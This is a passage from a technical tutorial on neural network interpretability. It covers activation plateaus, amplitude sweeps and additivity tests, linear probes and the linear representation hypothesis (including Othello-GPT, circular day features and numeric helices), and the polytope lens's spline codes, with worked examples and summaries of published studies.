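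Stable regions are much larger than linear regions. Qwen2-0.5B has smooth gates, so Janiak and colleagues counted the gate inputs in its last layer that had opposite signs at the two ends of the line. They found hundreds or thousands of sign changes for pairs whose output usually jumped only once. This undercounts the crossings because it ignores the other layers and any gate that switched and switched back.

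Training seems to create the plateaus. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from books, randomly initialised OLMo models gave nearly straight median curves. The jump became sharper as training went on, and was sharper in larger models. Interpolating after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma, an exception they don't explain.

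They suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the plateaus. Pairs whose curves never became steep consistently shared their last token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated, and the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends mostly on that token. Prompts that share it may also start closer together, and any smooth function looks straighter over a shorter distance. Dividing by the distance at α = 1 hides this difference in scale, so a fair comparison would use similar and dissimilar pairs of prompts for which B − A has the same length.

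A plateau makes the gradient a poor predictor of large changes. On the flat part, the gradient is small and predicts almost no effect, although moving all the way to B changes the output a great deal. Near the jump, it predicts far too large an effect. Attribution patching is vulnerable to both errors because it uses the gradient to extrapolate all the way to B.

### Are some directions special?

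One proposed explanation for why networks ignore small changes is that a network computing with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them while letting real features through. Such a network should respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

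They changed the residual stream after layer 2 at the last token of 30 short texts. Adding a vector also changes an activation's length, so they rotated the activation a towards a direction d instead:

a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·u

Here u is the part of d orthogonal to a, rescaled to length 1. They measured the response as the distance the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over the 30 texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response along the less responsive of the two.

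They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions. With φ as the mixing angle, and α₁ and α₂ as the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions, they fitted the exponent p in

(sin α·cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α·sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the boundary of the plateau is an ellipse, and mixtures reach it at the same distance as the pure directions do, once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. If p is larger, the boundary bulges outwards and a mixture has to go further to reach it.

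| Directions | How they were obtained | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Mean difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary directions that were most active on a text sample | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | Search for directions with the largest effect on a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random difference | Mean difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
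| Principal components | Directions of greatest variance in activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | Uniformly random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The random-difference baseline is the most useful comparison because it has the statistics of real activations and lacks only a shared concept. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. They also found mean values of p above 2 for contrastive directions in five other models, and when they changed the layer, the threshold or the measure of response, or added vectors instead of rotating.

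The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that the sine of the plateau-breaking angle is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large for an equal mixture as for a pure direction. At p = 2.42 this factor is 1.06, so the sine is only 6% larger for the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, they found exponents between 3 and 3.4, which fell to 2.3–2.6 when the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features. That network had only two layers and an unusual activation function, so these results are better evidence for the method than for any particular exponent in language models.

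A direction with an exponent above 2 is not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The plateaus may also have another cause, such as general robustness learned in training, or a tendency of the network to push unusual activations back towards those that normally occur.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how much changing an activation in different directions affected the model's next-token probabilities, and found that the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive one. A linear range measured with random vectors can therefore be badly wrong for a feature direction. They also found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had reported Gemma as an exception. The disagreement may be due to the different ways the two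 experiments changed the activation, but it is a good reason to measure the model you are using.

### Measurements where the response is close to linear

Small changes often do behave linearly. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, added a vector εJ to the residual stream of GPT-2-style models and measured the difference between the output scores of two candidate answers, such as "Madrid" and "London". If δy(εJ) is the measured change and y′(0) is the slope at ε = 0, their two error measures are

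nonlinearity = |δy(εJ) − ε·y′(0)| / |ε·y′(0)|

additivity error = |δy(ε(J₁ + J₂)) − δy(εJ₁) − δy(εJ₂)| / (|δy(εJ₁)| + |δy(εJ₂)|)

They call the second one "superposition error", where superposition means that effects add up, not that features are stored in superposition. At the last token after layer 7, both errors stayed mostly below 0.2 over the range they show. They note that very small ε can inflate the errors because the denominators approach zero. The sum of two orthogonal unit vectors is 1.41 times as long as either, so the additivity test makes a larger change than the separate tests do. When they compared gradients with measured effects at other sites, some matched well and others were strongly nonlinear.

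Linear approximations have also worked well for single neurons. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted individual neurons in seven models and tracked the probability of the correct answer to a factual question. They called a neuron linear if, for shifts between −2 and 2, the shift and the change in probability had a correlation of at least 0.95. Between 92% and 97% of sampled neurons met this threshold in six of the models, and 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B. When they shifted many neurons together by up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes weakened but was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons.

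Correlation is a lenient test of linearity. Over the range from 0 to 1, x and x² have a correlation of 0.97, yet the slope of x² at 0 is zero, so a gradient taken there would predict no change. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary gradients matched their fitted slopes well in size but often had the opposite sign, which they corrected by multiplying by the sign of the neuron's activation. For a nearly linear response, the signs should agree too. They may have differed because the shifts moved activations away from zero instead of always upwards. It is worth checking that the slope at the start of a sweep agrees with the gradient in both size and sign.

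### An amplitude sweep and an additivity test

The following test works for an input or for any internal activation, in ReLU and smooth networks alike.

1. Choose the site, the output measure, a set of inputs and the direction of the change you intend to make. A difference between two output scores is usually better than a probability, which can hardly change when it is already near 0 or 1.
2. Choose a natural unit of size. If you plan to replace one activation with another, use the difference between them, so that a size of 1 means a complete replacement. For a fixed direction, use the typical difference between real activations along it.
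3. Compute the slope at zero by automatic differentiation and confirm it with the small-step test described earlier for the Jacobian.
4. Make changes from about 0.01 to 2 units, with both signs, and compute the nonlinearity at each size.
5. Make two changes separately and together, and compute the additivity error. As a control, make a single change as long as the combined one.
6. Report the range of sizes over which the error stays below a stated tolerance, and how this range varies between inputs.

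In the XOR network at (0.6, 0.2), flipping a binary input is a change of 1, which gives a natural unit. The slope with respect to x₁ is 1, and the sweep gives:

| Change in x₁ | Predicted change in y | Actual change in y | Nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the linear range runs from −1 to 0.22 units. A sweep in only one direction would have missed this asymmetry. The distance to the nearest boundary, 0.14, does not show that the map works well for much larger decreases.

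In the additivity test, raising either input alone by 0.15 increases y by exactly 0.15, but raising both increases it by 0.1 instead of 0.3, an additivity error of 0.67. The combined change has length 0.21, and raising x₁ alone by that amount gives a nonlinearity of only 0.11. Length therefore explains only a small part of the additivity error, and the rest arises because both changes push the same unit towards its threshold.

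A relative error can be large simply because the slope is close to zero, so it should be interpreted alongside the effect of a full-sized change. If that effect is also negligible, the site probably doesn't matter for this output along the direction tested. If the effect is large, the activation is on a plateau and its gradient should not be used to rank it. You can instead run the full change or average gradients taken at several points along the path.

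It's best to plot the curves for individual inputs before averaging them. If each curve has a sharp jump but the jumps come at different perturbation sizes, the average can look almost straight. If the linear map holds for single changes but fails for combinations, you can still use the separate scores, but their sum isn't a reliable prediction of the joint effect. For a steering vector, the same sweep shows where doubling the strength stops doubling the effect.

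## Reading features with linear probes

A linear probe tests whether you can read a feature from an activation. You record activations on inputs whose feature values you know, fit an affine map from the activation to the value, and measure the error on new inputs. Fitting a probe is quick, but a low error doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. If the error is high, you may only have chosen the wrong label.

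### Why networks favour linear readout

Every unit computes the dot product of its weights with an activation, adds a bias and applies a threshold or a smooth version of one, so it is a linear probe followed by a nonlinearity. If a feature is linearly accessible, a single unit in the next layer can respond to it. If not, the network needs at least one more layer to extract it. Garg and colleagues quote this argument from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the linear representation hypothesis.

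The argument gives us reason to expect a feature to be linearly accessible by the time a later layer uses it, but no reason to expect this earlier. In the XOR network, for example, we can fit an affine map from the inputs to XOR by least squares on the four corners. XOR averages 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of x₂, so both slopes are zero and the best fit is 0.5 everywhere. The probe therefore gives the same output for both values of XOR, even though the inputs determine XOR completely. As shown earlier, a probe on the next layer can read XOR exactly.

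Such a failure can look like partial success when measured by accuracy. A linear classifier that outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0 computes OR rather than XOR, but it still gets three of the four corners right.

### Interference and thresholds

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each is either off (0) or on (1). A unit with weights (1, 0) is meant to detect the first. When only the second is on, the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the unit's dot product is 0.6 instead of 0. A bias of −0.6 followed by a ReLU silences it:

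| Features on | Activation | Dot product | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| First only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

The unit now responds exactly when the first feature is on, but its value is a poor measure of that feature's strength because it also depends on the second feature. If the first feature could also take the value 0.5, which is below the threshold, the unit would not respond to it.

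With two features in two dimensions, the weights (1, −0.75) do better. They give 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so they read the first feature exactly at any strength. Regression finds these weights if both features vary in the training data. If the second feature never occurs there, every activation lies along (1, 0), and the data don't determine the second weight. A fitting method biased toward small weights will then give (1, 0), and the probe will output 0.6 when the second feature appears alone, which is a false positive if the cut-off is 0.5. It's therefore worth including training inputs that contain related features but lack the one you are probing for.

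### How many features linear readout allows

When there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear probes can cancel all the interference, though it can be kept small with enough dimensions. By the bounds given earlier, if at most k of m features are active, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k for an unrestricted decoder and to k² for linear probes. These bounds rest on strong assumptions. Garg and colleagues assume that the activation is an exact sum of feature vectors with strengths between −1 and 1, and they require the linear probes to be within ε of the true strength on every allowed input. For the lower bound, ε must also be larger than √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 0.07 for a million features with ten active.

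The unrestricted decoder finds the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute strength among all those that would produce the activation. A single layer can't carry out that search, so the linear bounds are a better guide to what the next layer can read.

The upper bound comes from a simple construction. Each feature gets a vector whose d entries are randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, and the same vector serves as its probe. If d is large enough, there is at least an even chance that every pair of vectors has a dot product smaller than ε/k in size. The total interference then stays below ε, because at most k features are active. For k = 10 and ε = 0.5, about 22,700 dimensions are enough for a million features, and about 33,700 are enough for a billion. Raising k to 20 increases the figure for a million features to about 90,600.

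Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound by showing that with too few dimensions, some probe must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so turning on k such features together pushes the reading past the tolerance. They prove the same lower bound for on/off features when the probe's reading only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off, so thresholds don't raise capacity much in general.

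These guarantees cover the worst case, and typical inputs are much easier. When k active features have random vectors, their interference is usually around √(k/d). For ten features in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.05. A probe could therefore score very well on average and still fail on unusual combinations of features.

### Running a probe

1. Write down the model, the layer and token position, the feature, and the set of inputs that your claim is about.
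2. Record activations at every layer. Keep near-duplicates, such as sentences from the same template, on the same side of the split between training and test data.
3. Fit a regularised affine probe, and measure its error on the test data and on inputs from a different source.
4. Compare the score with the best guess you could make without activations, with the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model, and with a control task.
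5. Train a small nonlinear probe on the same data.
6. Change the activation along the feature and check whether the output changes as the feature would predict.

The choice of inputs can determine the result. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe word vectors, which reached 75% accuracy on one analogy test but less than 30% on a larger one. The best layer to probe also varies, though the studies they review mostly find the strongest results in the middle layers.

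Control tasks measure how well a probe can learn a task by itself. An affine probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation can fit any labels on 4,097 examples, as long as the activations are in general position, so its training accuracy there is uninformative. Testing on held-out data solves most of this problem, but it doesn't help if the probe has memorised a label for each word and the same words appear in the test set. To measure that, you can assign every distinct word a fixed random label, train the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang, whom Lee and colleagues credit with control tasks, called this difference selectivity.

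A nonlinear probe helps to explain a poor linear score:

| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The feature is linearly accessible | A causal test |
| Poor | Good | The information is there in another form | Another label, a later layer, or several probe outputs instead of one |
| Poor | Poor | The information is absent, or the probe had too little data | Another token position or more data |

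A nonlinear probe can score well on a feature the network hasn't computed, because the probe can compute the feature itself. For example, a probe with two ReLUs can read XOR perfectly from the inputs x₁ and x₂ by rebuilding the network's own hidden layer. The network hasn't computed XOR at that point, so the probe's success shows only that the inputs determine XOR.

The causal test needs some care because the vector that reads a feature may not be the vector that writes it, as in the XOR network. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which every feature's probe vector is almost orthogonal to its representation vector and the readings are still accurate. This requires long vectors, because two vectors with lengths close to 1 have to point in nearly the same direction for the reading to be accurate. A safer vector for the intervention is the average activation with the feature minus the average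 without it. This difference equals the representation vector if the linear sum holds and the other features have the same average strengths in both groups. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that behaviours better separated along this difference were easier to steer reliably.

### Othello-GPT and the wrong label

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid and flip the discs they capture. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no description of the board in its training data. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, found that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

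Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, and linear probes became almost perfect:

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
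| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each move number gives 61.8% without using any activations, so the first linear probe in the table had learned almost nothing. A linear probe on a randomly initialised network scored at most 37%, which makes the random network the weaker of the two baselines.

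The linear probe for colour fails because colour is again an XOR. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. An affine map that sees these two facts separately can't combine them this way, but a nonlinear probe can. On black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour trained only on those turns would work. You can test other cases where only the nonlinear probe succeeds by splitting the data by a variable that might be involved and training a linear probe on each part. If the separate probes work but their directions reverse between the parts, your label probably combines the network's feature with the variable you split on.

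Later work has supported this result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%, and finds that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they also learn the board's layout.

To test causation, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The earlier method, which edited activations by gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. Adding the direction at too few layers didn't change the predictions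 enough.

However, the model seems to use another method alongside the board to choose its moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in that part of the game, so the model seems to keep using the board too.

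### Strong, weak and causal versions of the hypothesis

If a new label can turn a nonlinear representation into a linear one, it's hard to say what would count as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish three versions of the hypothesis, including a strong one and a weak one. Under the strong version, networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, so one clear exception refutes it. The weak version, that networks represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that the exception wasn't one of the features meant.

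The causal version concerns pairs such as "king" and "queen", which differ in one concept. According to this version, the differences for all such pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. This version is more precise, but it applies only to concepts that have opposites. Researchers have found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and Lee and colleagues point out that this concept has no opposite.

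Their remedy is to tie each claim to one model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and to state an error tolerance. For Othello-GPT, such a claim would be that a linear probe at the fifth layer identifies squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with about 1% error on unseen games generated in the same way as the training games. Someone could disprove this claim without affecting any other. Such narrow claims are justified because similar features can behave differently in the same model. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo, in which linear maps captured relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but failed for relations whose terms occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

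### Days and months on a circle

The best-known exceptions to the strong version are circular features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims, that each feature lies along a line and that an activation is a sparse sum of features, and dispute only the first.

Any two one-dimensional features can be combined into a two-dimensional one, so Engels et al. needed a definition that excludes such combinations. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be a pair that does split. To look for irreducible features, they grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders, and found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles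 in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

They then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, while GPT-2 answered only 8 despite its circles. They numbered the days α = 0 to 6 and fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). To test whether the models use the circle, they moved this point to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

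Any point on such a circle is cos θ times one vector plus sin θ times another, so two linear features, cos θ and sin θ, describe it completely, and an affine probe can recover both. The circle is evidence against the claim that each feature has a single direction, but not against linear representation. Engels and colleagues also call their features linear, in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

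The circle affects which probes work. On an ideal circle, an affine probe that predicts the day's number, 0 to 6, would explain only 66% of the variance, because the number drops from 6 to 0 between two neighbouring days. Detecting a single day is easier. The dot product with that day's direction is 1 for the day itself and cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62 for its two neighbours. This interference is nearly the same as in the example with (0.6, 0.8), and a threshold removes it in the same way.

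It is unclear whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved an activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the model represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases with no reference to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size.

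They also moved the activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They took another direction, outside the circle's plane, from the difference between "late" and "early" prompts. An equally large change along that direction moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The model seems to have a usable direction for time of day, but not the one the circle suggested.

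Other results from Gupta and colleagues also favour seven separate states. Small changes to the activation had less effect near the seven days than between them, like the plateaus described earlier. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc between the days. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days by roughly the same vector. Removing this shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. A probe trained on a single sentence template may therefore need a different bias on other text.

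Gupta and colleagues note that days are discrete, and that part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the model's output scores for the names of days. A continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. For days, though, their results are consistent with a simpler description, in which seven ordinary directions happen to lie in the same plane.

### Numbers on a helix

A model can represent its inputs on a circle without calculating by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases.

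The model combined the two inputs at layer 18, but probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token position until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the input day. The intervention shows that the circle encodes the day, but it doesn't show how the model does the arithmetic.

Feucht and colleagues found other circles at layer 18, with periods suited to decimal numbers. They trained affine probes to predict sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T), where n is the sum, for every period T from 1 to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A period of 2 distinguishes odd from even, and a period of 10 gives the last digit. Changing activations along directions learned from plain addition also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, which is good evidence that the model uses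 these directions. But this required scaling up the radius of each circle by a factor of 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers in two-digit addition as helices, which combine such circles with a straight line. A simple example is the curve (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)), which rises steadily as n increases and completes one turn every ten steps. Like a circle, a helix contradicts the idea that each feature has a single direction, but its coordinates are still ordinary linear features. If a linear probe for a number does badly, it's worth fitting sines and cosines at several periods before deciding that the representation is nonlinear.

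### Positions stored as lengths

Recurrent networks are a more serious exception. As Lee and colleagues summarise, Csordás and colleagues found that gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time, store a token's position in the length of a vector. The points for different positions therefore lie in concentric layers, like an onion's.

A one-dimensional example shows why a linear probe fails here. Suppose a network stores token A as +1 and token B as −1, and doubles the value if the token came first. A token in first position is then stored as 2 or −2, and a token in second position as 1 or −1. An affine map that has the same value at 2 and −2 must be constant, so it can't distinguish the positions. No fixed vector represents position either, because moving a token from second place to first adds 1 for A and subtracts 1 for B.

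| Feature | How the network stores it | Against one direction per feature? | Against linear representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months in language models | Angle in a plane | Yes, unless each day or month counts as its own feature | No |
| Numbers in language models | Position on a helix | Yes | No |
| Token position in a GRU | Length of a vector | Yes | Yes, for that model and feature |

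This kind of code may be less useful in transformers, because normalisation removes the overall length of the residual stream before each layer reads it. Normalisation preserves the relative lengths of the stream's components, though, so the code is still possible. To check for it, you can give a probe the squared length of the activation within a chosen subspace as an extra input. In the example above, the squared lengths are 4 and 1, so a cut-off between them identifies the position perfectly.

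## Describing activations by linear region instead of by direction

A GRU can store a token's position in the length of a vector, which a description by direction alone would miss. Black and colleagues argue that length matters in ReLU networks generally, because scaling an activation can turn units in later layers on or off. They propose describing an activation by the linear region it falls in, an approach they call the polytope lens, though their experiments support it only in part.

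### What directions leave out

In a network of purely linear layers, doubling a hidden activation doubles every output score, so the predicted class stays the same. With ReLUs, the predicted class can change, as in the earlier cougar example. In the XOR network, doubling the input (0.6, 0.2) halves the output.

Black and colleagues also want to explain why many neurons and directions are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. When features are in superposition, some directions have to be polysemantic, and the network uses thresholds to suppress the interference. Each threshold is a boundary between linear regions, so Black and colleagues suggest that regions might separate meanings that share a direction.

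Black and colleagues suggest that a feature may be a group of nearby regions that apply similar affine maps. Two regions with a common boundary usually differ only in whether one unit is on. When only unit i switches on, the Jacobian changes by exactly uᵢwᵢᵀ, where wᵢ is the gradient of the unit's input with respect to the network's input, and uᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the unit's output. This change is usually small in a large network if no weights are unusually large, as Black and colleagues assume. It is large in the XOR network, where switching on the second unit reverses the sign of the whole Jacobian.

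### Turning gates into codes

1. Choose the layer whose activations you want to describe, and a span of layers starting there. Only gates in this span count, and a longer span divides the activations into more regions.
2. Write the activation pattern of these layers as a list of ones (on) and zeros (off), which Black and colleagues call a spline code. In the XOR network, the code is (1, 0) at s = 0.8 and (1, 1) at s = 1.5.
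3. Measure the Hamming distance between codes, which is the number of entries that differ. Here it is 1.
4. Cluster the codes. Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and can leave isolated points unassigned.
5. Read a random sample from each cluster, write a label, and test the label on members you haven't read. Report how many points have no cluster.
6. Repeat the analysis with the raw activations, and with an untrained copy of the network.

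Other papers use different names for the same kind of code. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014) calls it a "submask", *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) calls it a "neural code", and *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) calls it an "activation code".

You can also threshold the inputs of GELU units at zero to get a code, but two activations with the same code will then generally have different Jacobians. Black and colleagues point to a softer version in which each entry of the code lies between 0 and 1. Neither version includes attention, and Black and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to it.

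### Do regions separate the meanings of a direction?

The first prediction was that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions, each with a single meaning. Black and colleagues began by clustering activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-small run on text from the Pile. They inspected the clusters and judged that most had one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state.

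Clustering GPT2-small's codes also produced readable groups. One cluster from an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained different terms for the patients in medical trials. Others contained references to figures and tables, or spans of time. Some labels were less certain, such as "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

These clusters show that inputs with similar meanings tend to have similar activations and codes. This is weaker than the prediction, which is about a single direction. A direct test would be to collect images that activate the neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and check whether their codes separate the noses from the poles.

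The closest experiment used directions from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a few directions with non-negative strengths. Black and colleagues found 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT2-small and compared them with clusters of codes. The inputs closest to a direction mostly shared one meaning, as they did in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer. They count the first prediction as supported, but this result supports directions at least as much. It also covers only the inputs closest to each direction, where a direction is likely to look most consistent.

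### Are there more boundaries between classes?

The second prediction was that a trained network has more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Activations from different classes are also further apart, so Black and colleagues measured boundary density by dividing the Hamming distance between two codes by the straight-line distance between the activations. In a trained InceptionV1, this density was slightly lower for pairs from the same class (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The gap grew towards the output, and an untrained network didn't show lower density within classes.

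The tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the gap could still come from how they measured density. Suppose the boundaries were N randomly oriented hyperplanes through the origin. On average, a share θ/180° of them would separate two activations at an angle θ. For activations of length 1, the density would be 0.333N at 60 degrees and 0.354N at 90 degrees. The wider pair has a 6% higher density because straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle, even though these boundaries have nothing to do with classes.

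Comparing with an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because that network may not place different classes at wider angles. A better control would compare same-class and different-class pairs with matching angles and distances.

Black and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's activation to another's and measured the density around each point along the path. In an early layer, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed several times, but they describe the trend as relatively weak. Averaged over 200 interpolations, the density rose near the middle of the path in lower layers and varied less in later layers. They suggest the rise occurs because the path leaves the range of typical activations. If so, the rise is poor evidence of a boundary between meanings.

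### How far can you scale an activation?

The third prediction is that a direction keeps its meaning until scaling moves the activation through a dense group of boundaries. The network's predicted class should therefore tend to change where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues tested this by scaling activations in inception3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, and plotting boundary density alongside the class scores.

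The boundary density peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. When Black and colleagues scaled activations up, the density fell, but the predicted class still changed many times. They call the prediction partially supported and conclude that dense boundaries mark only the inner end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Even this is doubtful, because activations made of random noise showed the same peak. An untrained network showed no peak, so training seems to create it, but the peak doesn't depend on the activation representing anything in particular.

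Scaling an activation can change the predicted class without switching any gate. Inside one region, every score is an affine function of the scaling factor α. If one class has the score 2 + α, where the 2 comes from the biases, and another has 3α, the network predicts the first class below α = 1 and the second above it. Scaling inside a region therefore preserves the predicted class only if the constants don't affect the ranking of the scores, which qualifies Black and colleagues' expectation that scale doesn't affect directions there.

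To find out how far you can scale a direction, you can run the amplitude sweep described earlier and note where the top class changes. This is more reliable than counting boundaries.

### Codes compared with activations

Clustering codes is only worthwhile if it reveals something that clustering activations doesn't. Black and colleagues found readable clusters both ways, which doesn't settle the question. Srivastava and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using nearest neighbours instead of clusters. They used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions and the code records which one was largest. They classified each test image by the labels of the training images closest to it in the penultimate layer. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour images with 10 and 100 classes:

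| What the neighbours share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar activations | 9.63% | 37.54% |
| Similar values before taking the maximum | 10.11% | 41.37% |
| Similar codes | 11.36% | 43.63% |

The codes did worst on both datasets, although they kept most of the class information. Their advantage was their small size. The 4,096-bit codes for more than a million ImageNet photographs fit into about 0.5 GB.

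Codes work nearly as well as activations, which isn't surprising. In the example with random hyperplanes, the share of gates that differ between two activations estimates the angle between them. With 3,072 gates, as in one layer of GPT2-small, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.5 degrees at an angle of 60 degrees. Trained weights aren't random, but this suggests that clustering codes may often amount to clustering directions. A code retains information about an activation's length only through the biases. A fair test of a code that spans several layers would compare it with the combined activations of the same layers.

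The results also depend on the clustering algorithm. He and colleagues applied k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, to codes from five networks trained on MNIST. Its accuracy was at least 98.3% for four networks but only 69.9% for the fifth, a DenseNet. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 98.6% on the DenseNet's codes, so they contained class information that k-means failed to recover.

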